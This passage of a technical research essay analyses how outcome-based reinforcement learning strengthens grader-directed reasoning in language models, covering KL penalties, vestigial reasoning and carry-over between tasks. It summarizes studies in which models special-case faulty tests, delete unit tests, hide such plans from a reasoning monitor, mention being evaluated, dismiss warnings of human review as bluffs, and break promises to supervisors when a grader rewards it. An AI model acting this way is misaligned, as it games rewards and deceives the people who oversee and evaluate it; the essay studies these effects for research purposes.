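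Where the KL penalty is placed also affects which tokens it discourages. In the reward, the penalty applies to the whole rollout, so on average it penalizes each token for the unusual text that the token leads to. In the loss, it penalizes each token only for its own change in probability, and Tang and Munos describe the resulting gradient as partial at best. If a remark about the tests leads to exploit code that the reference model would almost never write, K1 in the reward penalizes the remark for that code, while K3 in the loss penalizes only the code.

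The KL penalty on later text can also favor a sentence. In the running example, a policy that always passes diverges from the reference by 0.36 nats after the sentence and 0.69 nats without it. This difference raises the sentence's optimal probability from 10% to 13.5%. A K3 term in the loss doesn't account for this difference. With K3, if $\beta$ is small and one later choice decides whether the rollout passes, the sentence's probability settles at about 12%.

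In Shah and colleagues' tests, putting K1 in the reward worked better than putting K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model's average scores were, in relative terms, 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside its training data. The Llama model's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science. The choice may matter less when the model stays close to the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with $\beta = 0.001$, K3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given divergence as the correct gradient. They expected larger differences in long runs that move far from the reference.

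There are several ways to correct the gradient. Shah and colleagues found that putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss corrects it when the rollouts come from the current model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that another estimator, K2, which is half the square of the log-ratio, has a biased value but an unbiased gradient, the opposite of K3. It therefore combines K3's value with K2's gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) instead multiplies K3 by the probability ratio that clipping uses. Differentiating this ratio restores the missing part of the gradient. A correction applied token by token in the loss still doesn't penalize a sentence for divergence from the reference model in the text that follows.

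### What recent recipes do

The penalty comes from training on human preferences, where the grader is a learned reward model that a policy can exploit if it drifts too far. Lambert notes in the online *Lecture 10* that training with verifiable rewards has different best practices. Published values of $\beta$ are small. GRPO's original recipe used 0.04, which according to Vojnovic and Yun was also the default in the widely used TRL library in early 2025. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses $\beta = 1$ as a stress test.

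GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a given $\beta$ has the effect of a smaller one on the original pass/fail scale. With four passes out of eight, a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.02, and with one pass out of eight it acts like 0.013. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the reward on hard prompts, where an exploit is most likely to be the only success. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at 0.04 the trained model may mostly reflect the reward.

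Many recipes omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* removed it on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and Wang and colleagues list many other GRPO variants without it. The main runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) also set $\beta$ to zero, and Shah and colleagues note that the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

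The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* help explain why practice differs. Lower values of $\beta$ gave better results in both stable forms, and on a code-reasoning task the run with no penalty did best. But when the rollouts came from a model several updates old, as they do in many large training systems, runs without a penalty became unstable. A penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ kept training stable, whether applied as K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

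*What Broke & Why* recommends a $\beta$ of at least 0.001 to prevent a failure, typically between steps 100 and 300, in which the training reward keeps rising while performance on held-out tasks falls. At that value the ceiling still exists, but a sentence that has overshot it returns very slowly. Suppose the sentence in the running example reached 90% before the model learned to pass without it. With K1 in the reward, the pull back toward 13.5% would be about one-fiftieth as strong as the push from a 20-point gap at the same frequency. Most runs would probably end long before the sentence returned to the ceiling.

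Other recipes keep a penalty but update the reference during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses $\beta = 0.001$ with a reference that is a moving average of the model being trained. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long runs, periodically replaces the reference with the latest version of the model. According to Huang and colleagues, ProRL does this because the penalty toward a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

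If each round of training reached its exact optimum, resets would not change the ceiling. Huang and colleagues show that $t$ such rounds multiply the base model's probabilities by $e^{tR/\beta}$, the same as one round with a penalty of $\beta/t$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ would therefore take the sentence from 10% to 13.5%, as one round at $\beta = 0.1$ does. They also prove that if the rounds come close enough to the optimum, then on most prompts the model keeps giving a best response at least half as often as the base model did. That guarantee doesn't cover what share of the best responses contain a given sentence.

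Real rounds stop early and include sampling noise, so each reset carries over any change in the sentence's probability. If a useless remark has drifted from 10% to 30% before a reset, the penalty then pulls it toward 30% instead of 10%. *What Broke & Why* raises a related concern, that refreshing the reference weakens the anchor to the base model's abilities, and advises keeping the base model as a fixed reference. A moving-average reference has the same weakness, since it slowly takes on the drift that the penalty is meant to reverse.

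## Sentences that outlast their usefulness, and carry-over to other tasks

A sentence aimed at the grader can stay common long after it has stopped affecting the result. Training makes the sentence more likely while it raises the pass rate. Once it stops helping, the average change training makes to its probability falls to zero but doesn't turn negative. The sentence can also spread to tasks where it never helped, because every update changes parameters that the model uses on all tasks.

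### How a sentence loses its benefit

In the running example, the sentence about empty input helps because it makes the model more likely to write a check for empty input. Suppose again that the model passes 80% of the time with the check and 30% without it. If it writes the check in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 40% of rollouts without it, the pass rates are 70% and 50%, the same as before. But training also credits the check, whether or not the sentence came before it. Once the model always writes the check, it passes 80% of the time with or without the sentence.

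The sentence's frequency then stays roughly where it was when the gap closed. With a single logit and exact average updates, that frequency depends on how long the benefit lasted. If a constant gap lasts just long enough to raise the sentence from 10% to 20%, a gap lasting twice as long would raise it to about 50%, and one lasting four times as long would raise it to about 90%. A sentence that appears in nine out of ten rollouts of a finished model may therefore give that model no benefit.

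Little in the usual training recipe would remove a sentence that is no longer useful. A length penalty discourages the extra tokens, and a KL penalty pulls the sentence's frequency back toward its frequency in the reference model, but many recipes have neither or set them very low. Without these penalties, the sentence's frequency changes only through noise and updates from other text.

The post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* gives a general version of this argument. It compares reinforcement learning to evolution, which leaves behind organs that no longer have a function, and proposes that much of a chain of thought is likewise an artifact of training. A model can reach an answer by writing out the steps or by computing it internally in a single forward pass, the one run of the network that produces the next token. Early in training, correct written steps correlate with success. If the model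 later learns to compute the answer internally just as well, training no longer favors the written steps, and the mix of the two methods at that point becomes permanent.

### The loan-approval test

The post tests this on a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants and rejecting American ones. The trained model followed the rule without mentioning it and wrote irrelevant reasoning about the application instead.

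If that reasoning is vestigial, the model should do about as well without it. Arditi forced the trained model to begin its response with the recommendation, so that it couldn't reason first, and counted how often the recommendation matched the hidden rule.

| Condition | Matches the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then recommendation | 99.5% |
| Recommendation only, original prompt | 73.6% |
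| Recommendation only, prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the model can usually do the work internally, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. The size of the drop matters, though, because there are only two possible recommendations. If guessing would match the rule half the time, the model kept between 48% and 63% of its margin over chance. The format clearly explains some of the loss, since changing only the prompt recovered almost eight points. The rest could also come from the format, or the model could still have needed some of its reasoning. Briefly training the model further without reasoning would help tell these apart, because a model that can already apply the rule internally should adapt quickly to the new format.

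The test also removes all the reasoning at once, so it shows that the model can often manage without reasoning, but not which sentences had stopped mattering.

### Correlation with reward, or an effect on it

A sentence is reinforced on average only if it correlates with reward among rollouts that share the prefix before it, and that correlation is an effect of the sentence. The post's claim that reasoning is reinforced when it correlates with reward, even if it didn't cause the reward, is too broad when applied to pooled rollouts. In the earlier example, the remark "That should cover what the tests look for" appeared mostly in passing rollouts, yet the updates to its probability averaged zero.

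The post's main evidence fits this stricter version. Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and found that training made the model mention the relevant attribute more often if using it had initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if using it had correlated with wrong ones. One rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, and another was to approve those with a negative one. A model that mentions net income will usually treat a high income as a reason to approve, so mentioning it leads to correct answers under the first rule and wrong answers under the second, where training suppresses it. In both cases, the mention probably affected the reward at the time.

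Causal credit can produce a misleading explanation. Suppose that, under the rule that favors Canadians, the model approves a Canadian applicant's loan 70% of the time after writing "The applicant has a stable job" and 50% of the time otherwise. The remark has nothing to do with the rule, but it makes approval more likely and approval earns the reward, so the remark has a pass-rate gap of 20 points and becomes more common. Later the model learns to approve every Canadian and the gap closes, but the remark stays. A reader would think the job was the reason for the approval, which may have been true early in training but no longer is.

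The post is right that training includes no check on whether the model still needs a sentence. But if a finished model often writes a useless sentence, there must be a cause. The sentence may have raised the pass rate earlier in training, or the original model may already have written it often. Chance, clipping, length normalization, or updates from other text that changed shared parameters may also have made it more frequent.

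It can be hard to tell whether a passage is useless. In an OpenAI experiment discussed in the post, a model could earn reward by deleting the unit tests. When only the outcome counted, the model stated this plan openly and briefly. When a monitor also penalized reasoning that mentioned the plan, the model wrote what looked like a long attempt to solve the problem and ended with a vague phrase about adapting to the tests. The post speculates that the long attempt is left over from a time when it was useful. But the attempt may still have been earning credit, because a rollout full of apparently honest work is less likely to contain an open statement of the plan, and the model lost its reward when it made such a statement.

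Hints in the prompt are a simpler case. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with the expected answer leaked into the prompt. The models often used the hint without mentioning it and made up other reasons for their answer. Outcome-based training made them mention the hint slightly more often, but the increase soon leveled off. The pass-rate gap may explain the plateau. If the model follows the hint whether or not it mentions the hint, the mention doesn't affect reward, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it.

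### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

The loan test covers one small task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked a related measure over training on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. They cut the reasoning off after each token $k$, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. Their score for *causal importance of reasoning* is

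$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Here each distribution covers only two outcomes, giving that answer or not. The score is close to zero if the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason, and high if the answer became likely only near the end.

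With a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on final answers lowered this score on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks finished below 0.1. The score rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one matrix-transformation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results.

The researchers then trained a second set of models that had to answer without any reasoning. This is a better check than forcing an answer from a model that has always reasoned, because the second set could adapt to answering directly during training. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with low scores both for causal importance and for whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, the models that answered directly did slightly better, by 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks with a high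 score on either measure, the models that reasoned did better by 0.18. So on a substantial share of these puzzles, the reasoning model had learned the task without needing the text it wrote.

The model's reasoning at the start of training makes a large difference. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model. With 64 such examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without them. We would expect this if outcome-based training can only credit useful steps that the model already sometimes writes. Adding the CIR score to the reward also raised causal importance, with no clear loss of accuracy. However, this reward gives a rollout credit for any text on which the answer depends, and a model might also raise the score just by delaying its decision.

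Other measurements suggest that outcome-based training often weakens the link between reasoning and answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which such training lowered the faithfulness of reasoning by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. It also cites an evaluation of 12 open models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. When researchers corrupted individual steps, changes made after about 70 to 85% of the chain no longer affected the answer. A closing remark about what the tests will check would fall in that last stretch, although it might affect code the model has yet to write more than a number it has already computed.

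### The effect of a single step

A low CIR score means the whole chain has little influence on the answer. To find the effect of one sentence, one can compare continuations sampled from just before and just after it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this for every step in responses to mathematics problems, with 50 continuations per step. They usually gave a continuation a reward of 1 if it reached the same final answer as the original response. When the original response was correct, the average reward equals the pass rate.

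In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching the correct answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Both steps look like ordinary self-checking. Language models that judged steps from their text alone fell well short of the best achievable accuracy at identifying which ones mattered. Fine-tuning a judge for this task helped a lot on incorrect responses but much less on correct ones. Reading or counting remarks about hidden tests would presumably be no better a way to tell whether they raise the pass rate.

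Steps with a large effect were fairly rare. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the expected reward by more than 10 percentage points. In the running example, the value rises by 18 points, from 52% to 70%, but with 50 continuations on each side the standard error is almost 10 points, so even an effect that large is hard to establish for a single step. They therefore looked for lasting changes across many neighboring steps instead of testing each one separately.

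Du and colleagues also found that larger models and models in thinking mode did better mainly because more of their responses had a high chance of success from the first step. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that stayed likely to succeed throughout rose from 24% to 61% for the smallest model. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to respond, but the result doesn't show that, because the continuations include all the later reasoning. A model that reliably works through a long multiplication has a high chance of success from the first token, and no single step raises it much, but the model might still fail if it had to answer at once.

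The same problem affects sentences that the model nearly always writes, because the value before such a sentence already includes most of its benefit. A sentence can therefore look unimportant either because it has no effect or because it is so common, and only removing it can show which is true.

### Inserting and removing sentences

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) ran such a test on sentences similar to those discussed here, which raise the possibility that the model is being evaluated. They used eight open-weight reasoning models and four 500-item benchmarks on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

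To remove evaluation-aware sentences, they cut the reasoning just before the first one and resampled until the model finished without any. As a control, they resampled from just after that sentence. To test insertion, they added an evaluation-aware sentence to reasoning that had none, either at the start or about a third of the way through. The control was an inserted sentence about the model's own thinking that didn't mention evaluation. They also compared responses to the same prompt that naturally contained evaluation-aware sentences with responses that didn't.

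The shifts were mostly small. Insertion a third of the way through had an effect size of at most 0.06 on any benchmark, and removal at most 0.12 (by convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium). The natural comparison showed differences of up to 3.7 percentage points. Insertion at the very start had larger effects. On political questions, it shifted answers toward noncommittal ones by 11.3 points, while the same insertion a third of the way through had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the direction of an answer is set early and that the mention of evaluation comes afterward.

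The pooled figures average over some large differences between models. One model's political answers moved 26.1 points toward the left, while others became more noncommittal, and these changes partly cancel out. Removing evaluation-aware sentences was also difficult, because models often wrote another one within the limit of 20 attempts. Even when they didn't write the idea down, they may still have represented it internally.

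*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this question as mixed. It cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that Kimi K2.5's statements that it was being evaluated caused it to refuse more requests on one safety benchmark. It also describes an experiment in which fine-tuning models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer, even though their reasoning didn't mention evaluation. So if removing such statements has little effect, that doesn't show that recognizing an evaluation has little effect.

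None of these studies measured a pass-rate gap, because their outcomes were benchmark answers, not training rewards. But the same method could measure one using a saved training checkpoint, its training prompts and its grader. A researcher would find rollouts that contain a grader-directed sentence. From the prefix just before that sentence, the model would write many continuations that begin with such a sentence and many that don't, and the grader would score them all.

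The continuations without the sentence should exclude it only at the branch point. Rejecting every continuation that mentions the grader later, as in the removal test, could leave mostly rollouts that went smoothly and make the sentence look harmful. The sentences should also be ones the model wrote itself, because an inserted sentence may come at a point where the model would never write it, and training gives no credit there.

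Sampling equal numbers of both kinds also saves a lot of computation. Detecting the 20-point gap in the running example at two standard errors takes about 46 continuations of each kind, or 92 in total, compared with about 240 when the sentence appears naturally in 10% of rollouts. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 10,000 instead of 28,000.

Repeating the measurement at several checkpoints would test the vestigial account directly. A vestigial sentence should have a positive gap early in training and a gap near zero later, while its frequency stays high. If the gap was zero from the beginning and the frequency still rose, something else must have caused the rise.

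### How credit on one task spreads to others

One such cause is an update on a different task. Suppose the model writes token $a$ after prefix $s$ and the rollout has advantage $A$. For a small step, the log-probability of another token $b$ after another prefix $s'$ changes by about

$$\alpha A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s')$$

The dot product is positive when moving the parameters in similar directions makes both tokens more probable. This is likely when both tokens begin a sentence about hidden tests in similar coding tasks. Crediting one such sentence also makes the others more probable.

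Carry-over between tasks favors habits that help a little on many tasks over wording that helps a lot on one. Suppose a sentence specific to one task has a gap of 20 points there and a frequency of 10%, which gives it an average push of 0.018. A general habit of considering what the tests might cover has the same frequency but a gap of only 2 points on each of 500 tasks, so its own push on each task is 0.0018. If 5% of each push carries over to every other task, the other 499 tasks add about 0.045, and the total of 0.047 is more than twice the push on the specific sentence. The habit would still get a push of about 0.045 on another similar task where it is useless.

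Pooling also reduces the noise, because the rollouts needed to detect a two-point gap can come from all 500 tasks, about 56 from each. The 5% figure is invented, and the real value surely depends on how similar the tasks are. The habit could also lower the pass rate on some tasks, and those updates would carry over to other tasks too.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, measured this carry-over in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They took one gradient step on a single prompt and action, then measured how the probabilities of actions after other prompts changed. The probabilities shifted noticeably, and the same action after a different prompt shifted most. Prompts in ALFWorld are much more alike than grade-school mathematics problems, because each turn's prompt adds only one new observation to the previous one.

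They wanted to explain why agents keep making the same mistakes after training. If an action has probability $q$ and raises the risk of failure by $r$, its expected push from GRPO without standard-deviation normalization is $-q(1-q)r$. This is the formula for the running example's sentence with a negative gap, so training should make the action rarer. Yet their agent became more likely to repeat certain unproductive actions, even though repetition was more common in failed rollouts than in successful ones. They propose that updates to good actions in similar situations push the bad ones up by some amount $c$.

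The correction is strongest at $q = 0.5$ and weak when $q$ is near 0 or 1. With a risk of 20 points and a constant outside push of 0.018, the correction and the push balance at frequencies of 10% and 90%. The bad action settles at 10% if it starts below 90%, but keeps rising toward 100% if it starts above 90%. A useless sentence has no risk and therefore no correction, so a steady outside push of any size will make it more common for as long as the push lasts.

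The single-step measurement shows that carry-over exists, but Liu and colleagues didn't establish that it caused the repetition. The constant push is also a simplification. They say the push fades as the good actions become nearly certain and have less advantage left to carry over. Clipping could also have contributed to the repetition, since it tends to protect actions that are already common.

### How far the carry-over reaches

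One experiment suggests that carry-over can reach well beyond similar prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single problem. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. The model improved in every area of mathematics the benchmark covers, and its accuracy on a set of school science questions rose from 48.0% to 55.8%.

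Words associated with self-reflection also became more common on the test problems, which the model had not trained on. This is similar to the spread we would expect for remarks about graders if the argument is right. But training on the 1,209 problems made those words slightly less common and improved accuracy just as much, so the increase wasn't necessary for the accuracy gain.

Some of the improvement came from the model learning to format its answers correctly, rather than from credit. The recipe also included an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. This bonus alone raised accuracy by 27 points, with no reward for correct answers. Accuracy on the training problem was close to 100% before step 100. After that, most groups of rollouts had no variation in reward, but test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps.

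In the same runs, after about 1,800 steps, the model's reasoning on the training problem had turned into long, unintelligible passages in several languages, mixed in with the correct calculation. The answer was still right, so the reward did not penalize these passages. The entropy bonus may have helped to produce them. The model's reasoning on the test problems remained readable, so training on a single prompt changed some habits across many problems but others almost entirely on that prompt.

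### Honest solutions with reasoning about tests

The experiment that comes closest to testing grader-directed sentences examined whether reasoning about tests can carry over into exploiting them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with the test cases in the prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that input as a special case. The researchers counted such special cases as hacks and used a language model to detect them.

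They built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated solutions with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled up to ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, removed any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the system prompt removed, as if it had written the solutions without any encouragement to hack.

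On new problems of the same type, the model hacked substantially more than before, although every solution it had trained on was honest. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training examples, hacking declined.

The carry-over probably came from the reasoning that preceded the honest code. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, said it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. Most traces were not especially suspicious. Of ten that one of the researchers sampled at random, seven looked innocent, one was borderline, and in two the model considered accommodating the wrong test or tried to do so before giving an honest solution.

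Training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In all of these models, hacking was more common than after training with the system prompt kept in. Models sometimes pick up traits from another model's output even when the text contains no visible trace of them, but this usually happens only when the two models share a base. It therefore can't easily explain the whole result, though it may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

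This was supervised fine-tuning, which works differently from the training in the rest of this account. There was no reward or baseline, and every token in every example got the same upward push. If a sentence appears in a share $f$ of the examples at some branch point and the model writes it with probability $\pi$, the average push on its logit is

$$f(1-\pi) - (1-f)\pi = f - \pi$$

The push on a sentence, $f - \pi$, doesn't depend on the pass rate. When a model trains equally on everything it writes, $f$ equals $\pi$ and nothing changes on average, which is why uniform weights barely moved the model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Here the examples came from rollouts with a system prompt, and training left it out, so $f$ and $\pi$ can differ. If 32% of the examples state an intention to pass the tests, and the model would state it in 10% of rollouts without the system prompt, the push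 is $0.32 - 0.10 = +0.22$ whether or not the statement helps.

The formula may also explain why the models responded differently. The examples contain no hacks, so the direct push against hacking is $-\pi$, where $\pi$ is now the model's own hack rate. This push is weak for a model that rarely hacks, and the indirect effect of more reasoning about tests can be larger. If a model hacks most of the time, the push is strong and hacking declines.

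The experiment shows that once something has strengthened these sentences, they can change what a model does, even if they led to honest solutions in the training data. It doesn't show that outcome-based reinforcement learning would strengthen them. According to the post, its procedure is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. The experiment also didn't include training on the code without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that this test would be valuable.

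*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates responses with prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains the model on those responses paired with prompts that permit it. This kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions or become sycophantic, even though the training signal mistakenly rewarded such behavior. The prompt paired with a response during training can thus make later misbehavior more or less likely.

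### The words and the computation behind them

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) sees the perfect-labels result as support for the view in Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In Turner's words, "What reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it." On this view, training strengthens whatever the model was doing when the reward came, rather than simply selecting a model that tries to get reward. A model that arrives at honest code by thinking about how to satisfy the tests therefore becomes more inclined to think that way.

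A commenter on the post objects that the experiment tested something narrower than Turner's claim. It showed that what a model writes in its reasoning affects how it behaves later, whereas Turner's claim is about why the model wrote it. The gradient points toward whatever change most easily makes the same tokens more probable, which could strengthen a different internal computation from the one that produced them. The commenter still thinks Turner's claim is probably true to a large extent, but less strongly than the claim about written reasoning.

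The experiment's design supports the reply. The model originally wrote about passing the tests partly because a system prompt told it to pass them. That prompt was absent during training, so the update could not rely on whatever computation had responded to it. The update had to make the same words more probable in some other way, perhaps by strengthening a general tendency to pay attention to tests.

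In ordinary outcome-based training, the model writes and learns from a rollout under the same prompt, so the computation that produced a sentence is active again when the optimizer calculates the update. Strengthening that computation is often an easy way to make the sentence more probable, which makes Turner's claim more plausible in this setting. The claim could still fail, because a model could learn to write "The hidden tests probably check empty input" as a stock phrase at a certain point in its reasoning, without the reasoning about tests that once produced it.

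If training has strengthened an internal computation about the grader, that computation should affect the code even in rollouts that never mention tests, whereas strengthening only the phrase should not. To test this, researchers could take rollouts without grader-directed sentences and compare the code written by checkpoints from before and after training. They could also block the internal activations that best predict such sentences and see whether the code changes. When Zhu and colleagues replaced activations in a similar way for long reasoning, most of the accuracy gain disappeared, so for that habit, at least, training had changed something internal that affected the answers.

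## What training records show about grader-directed sentences

Grader-directed sentences became more common during outcome-based training of OpenAI's o3 and the open model OLMo 3. The published records include counts of these sentences but no comparison of rewards between rollouts with and without them. The records therefore make some explanations for the increase less likely, but they can't show how much of it came from the credit these sentences received.

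### A tenfold increase during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested checkpoints of o3 from part of its capability training, before any safety training. They used alignment evaluations, which tempt a model to lie, falsify records or underperform on purpose. The share of responses in which the model said it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, but it stayed at zero on internal tests of hard engineering tasks. Metagaming, a broader category that also includes other reasoning about grading and oversight, increased on both kinds of test.

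The model had not trained on alignment scenarios, so the increase there must have carried over from other tasks through shared parameters. This does not explain how the increase started. Sentences about hidden tests may have become common on coding tasks because they raised the pass rate, or for some other reason, and then spread.

More recent OpenAI runs also showed an increase, which chance drift doesn't explain well, because drift should make the habit rarer about as often as it makes it more common. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" also were rare early in training, then became more frequent and referred more often to something outside the story of the task. Clipping doesn't explain the increase well either, since it tends to make rare sentences rarer. But these runs may have shared graders, data and settings, so a systematic bias could have recurred in all of them.

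Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether metagaming increased simply because the model wrote longer reasoning, which left more room for such remarks. In Log Falsification, a scenario that gives the model a strong incentive to falsify readings that exceed a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same.

This result rules out longer reasoning as the cause in that scenario, but it doesn't test length normalization, whose effect depends on the lengths of passing and failing attempts on the training tasks. The published account omits how the run normalized its loss and whether it used a KL penalty.

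As far as OpenAI observed, successful reward hacking stayed very rare across all the training environments during this period, so most of the credit these sentences received probably didn't come from exploits. Some of it still could have, because methods like GRPO give the largest weight to a rare success on a hard prompt. The sentences may also have helped the model solve tasks honestly, or not helped at all.

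Another comparison suggests that the model had learned more than a stock phrase. In one version of a scenario, the model is told that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In another, scoring below the threshold will block it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training only in the first version. A fixed phrase would presumably have become more common in both, although the first version also gives the model more of a dilemma to think about.

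Over this period, the model didn't get significantly better at identifying which transcripts came from evaluations when asked afterward. Training seems to have made it more inclined to mention evaluations without making it better at recognizing them. Any of the mechanisms that raise the probability of an existing sentence could have this effect.

### Whether behavior changed too

A sentence can become common without affecting what the model does. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test of whether o3's behavior had also changed. The prompt instructs the model to output one kind of number, while a stray field suggests that outputting the other kind earns a reward.

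A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did, across different wordings of the instruction. The model followed the hint more often as training went on when the field was named "score" or "grade", but the late checkpoint didn't follow it when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". The late checkpoint also decoded and acted on a hint written in Brainfuck, a hard-to-read programming language.

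Warnings reduced this behavior without eliminating it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included a warning that doing so would be misaligned or that a human would review the reasoning. When warned of review, it often reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat was a bluff.

If any stray field could trigger the behavior, "cost" should have worked about as well as "score". The model evidently responded to the words' meaning, which is hard to explain by drift in a few phrases. But the test uses samples from saved checkpoints, so it can't show which updates taught the model to respond this way.

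A hint in the prompt can also look like a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by using fine-tuning to change what the model believed about its grader. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed. For a style $f$, their measure is

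$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader rewards } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader rewards its opposite}$$

Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so an effect that comes only from making a style more salient should mostly cancel out. If the model instead follows the other authority, the gap is negative.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints of the o3 run, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The researchers then tested honesty with a task that the model can't complete without a restricted tool it has promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows the share of responses that broke the promise.

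| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues validated the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. On short Python tasks, models fine-tuned to please a particular authority had their largest gap in that authority's favor.

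These results suggest that training strengthens the computation behind words about a grader as well as the words themselves. The late checkpoint's decisions depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, and the model could act on those beliefs without writing them down. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained the action without the reasoning.

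Length bias alone would explain this poorly if it only preserved useless remarks, but it could still have contributed indirectly. In the experiment with honest solutions to faulty tests, making sentences about tests more likely seemed to make exploits more common. The same could happen whatever made those sentences more likely, including length bias.

The trend also comes from a single model lineage, and its strength varied between evaluations. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the rate before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

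### Which stage of training adds the sentences

OpenAI's records cover one stage of training, but the developers of OLMo 3 released checkpoints from every stage. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used these checkpoints in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* to look for the stage where such sentences appear. They ran each checkpoint eight times on each of 444 harmful or adversarial requests, and a language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned that the request might be a test.

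At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the chains of thought contained grader-directed sentences. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate, preference training sharply lowered it, and reinforcement learning raised it again. Between steps 50 and 2,300 of the RLVR stage, the rate grew about 1.5-fold on average across five benchmarks, and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts and the lowest rates.

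The first increase came from the fine-tuning data. On 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of the responses used for supervised fine-tuning mentioned a possible test. Supervised training moves the frequency of such sentences toward the share of examples that contain them, so a model that started near 1% would write them more often.

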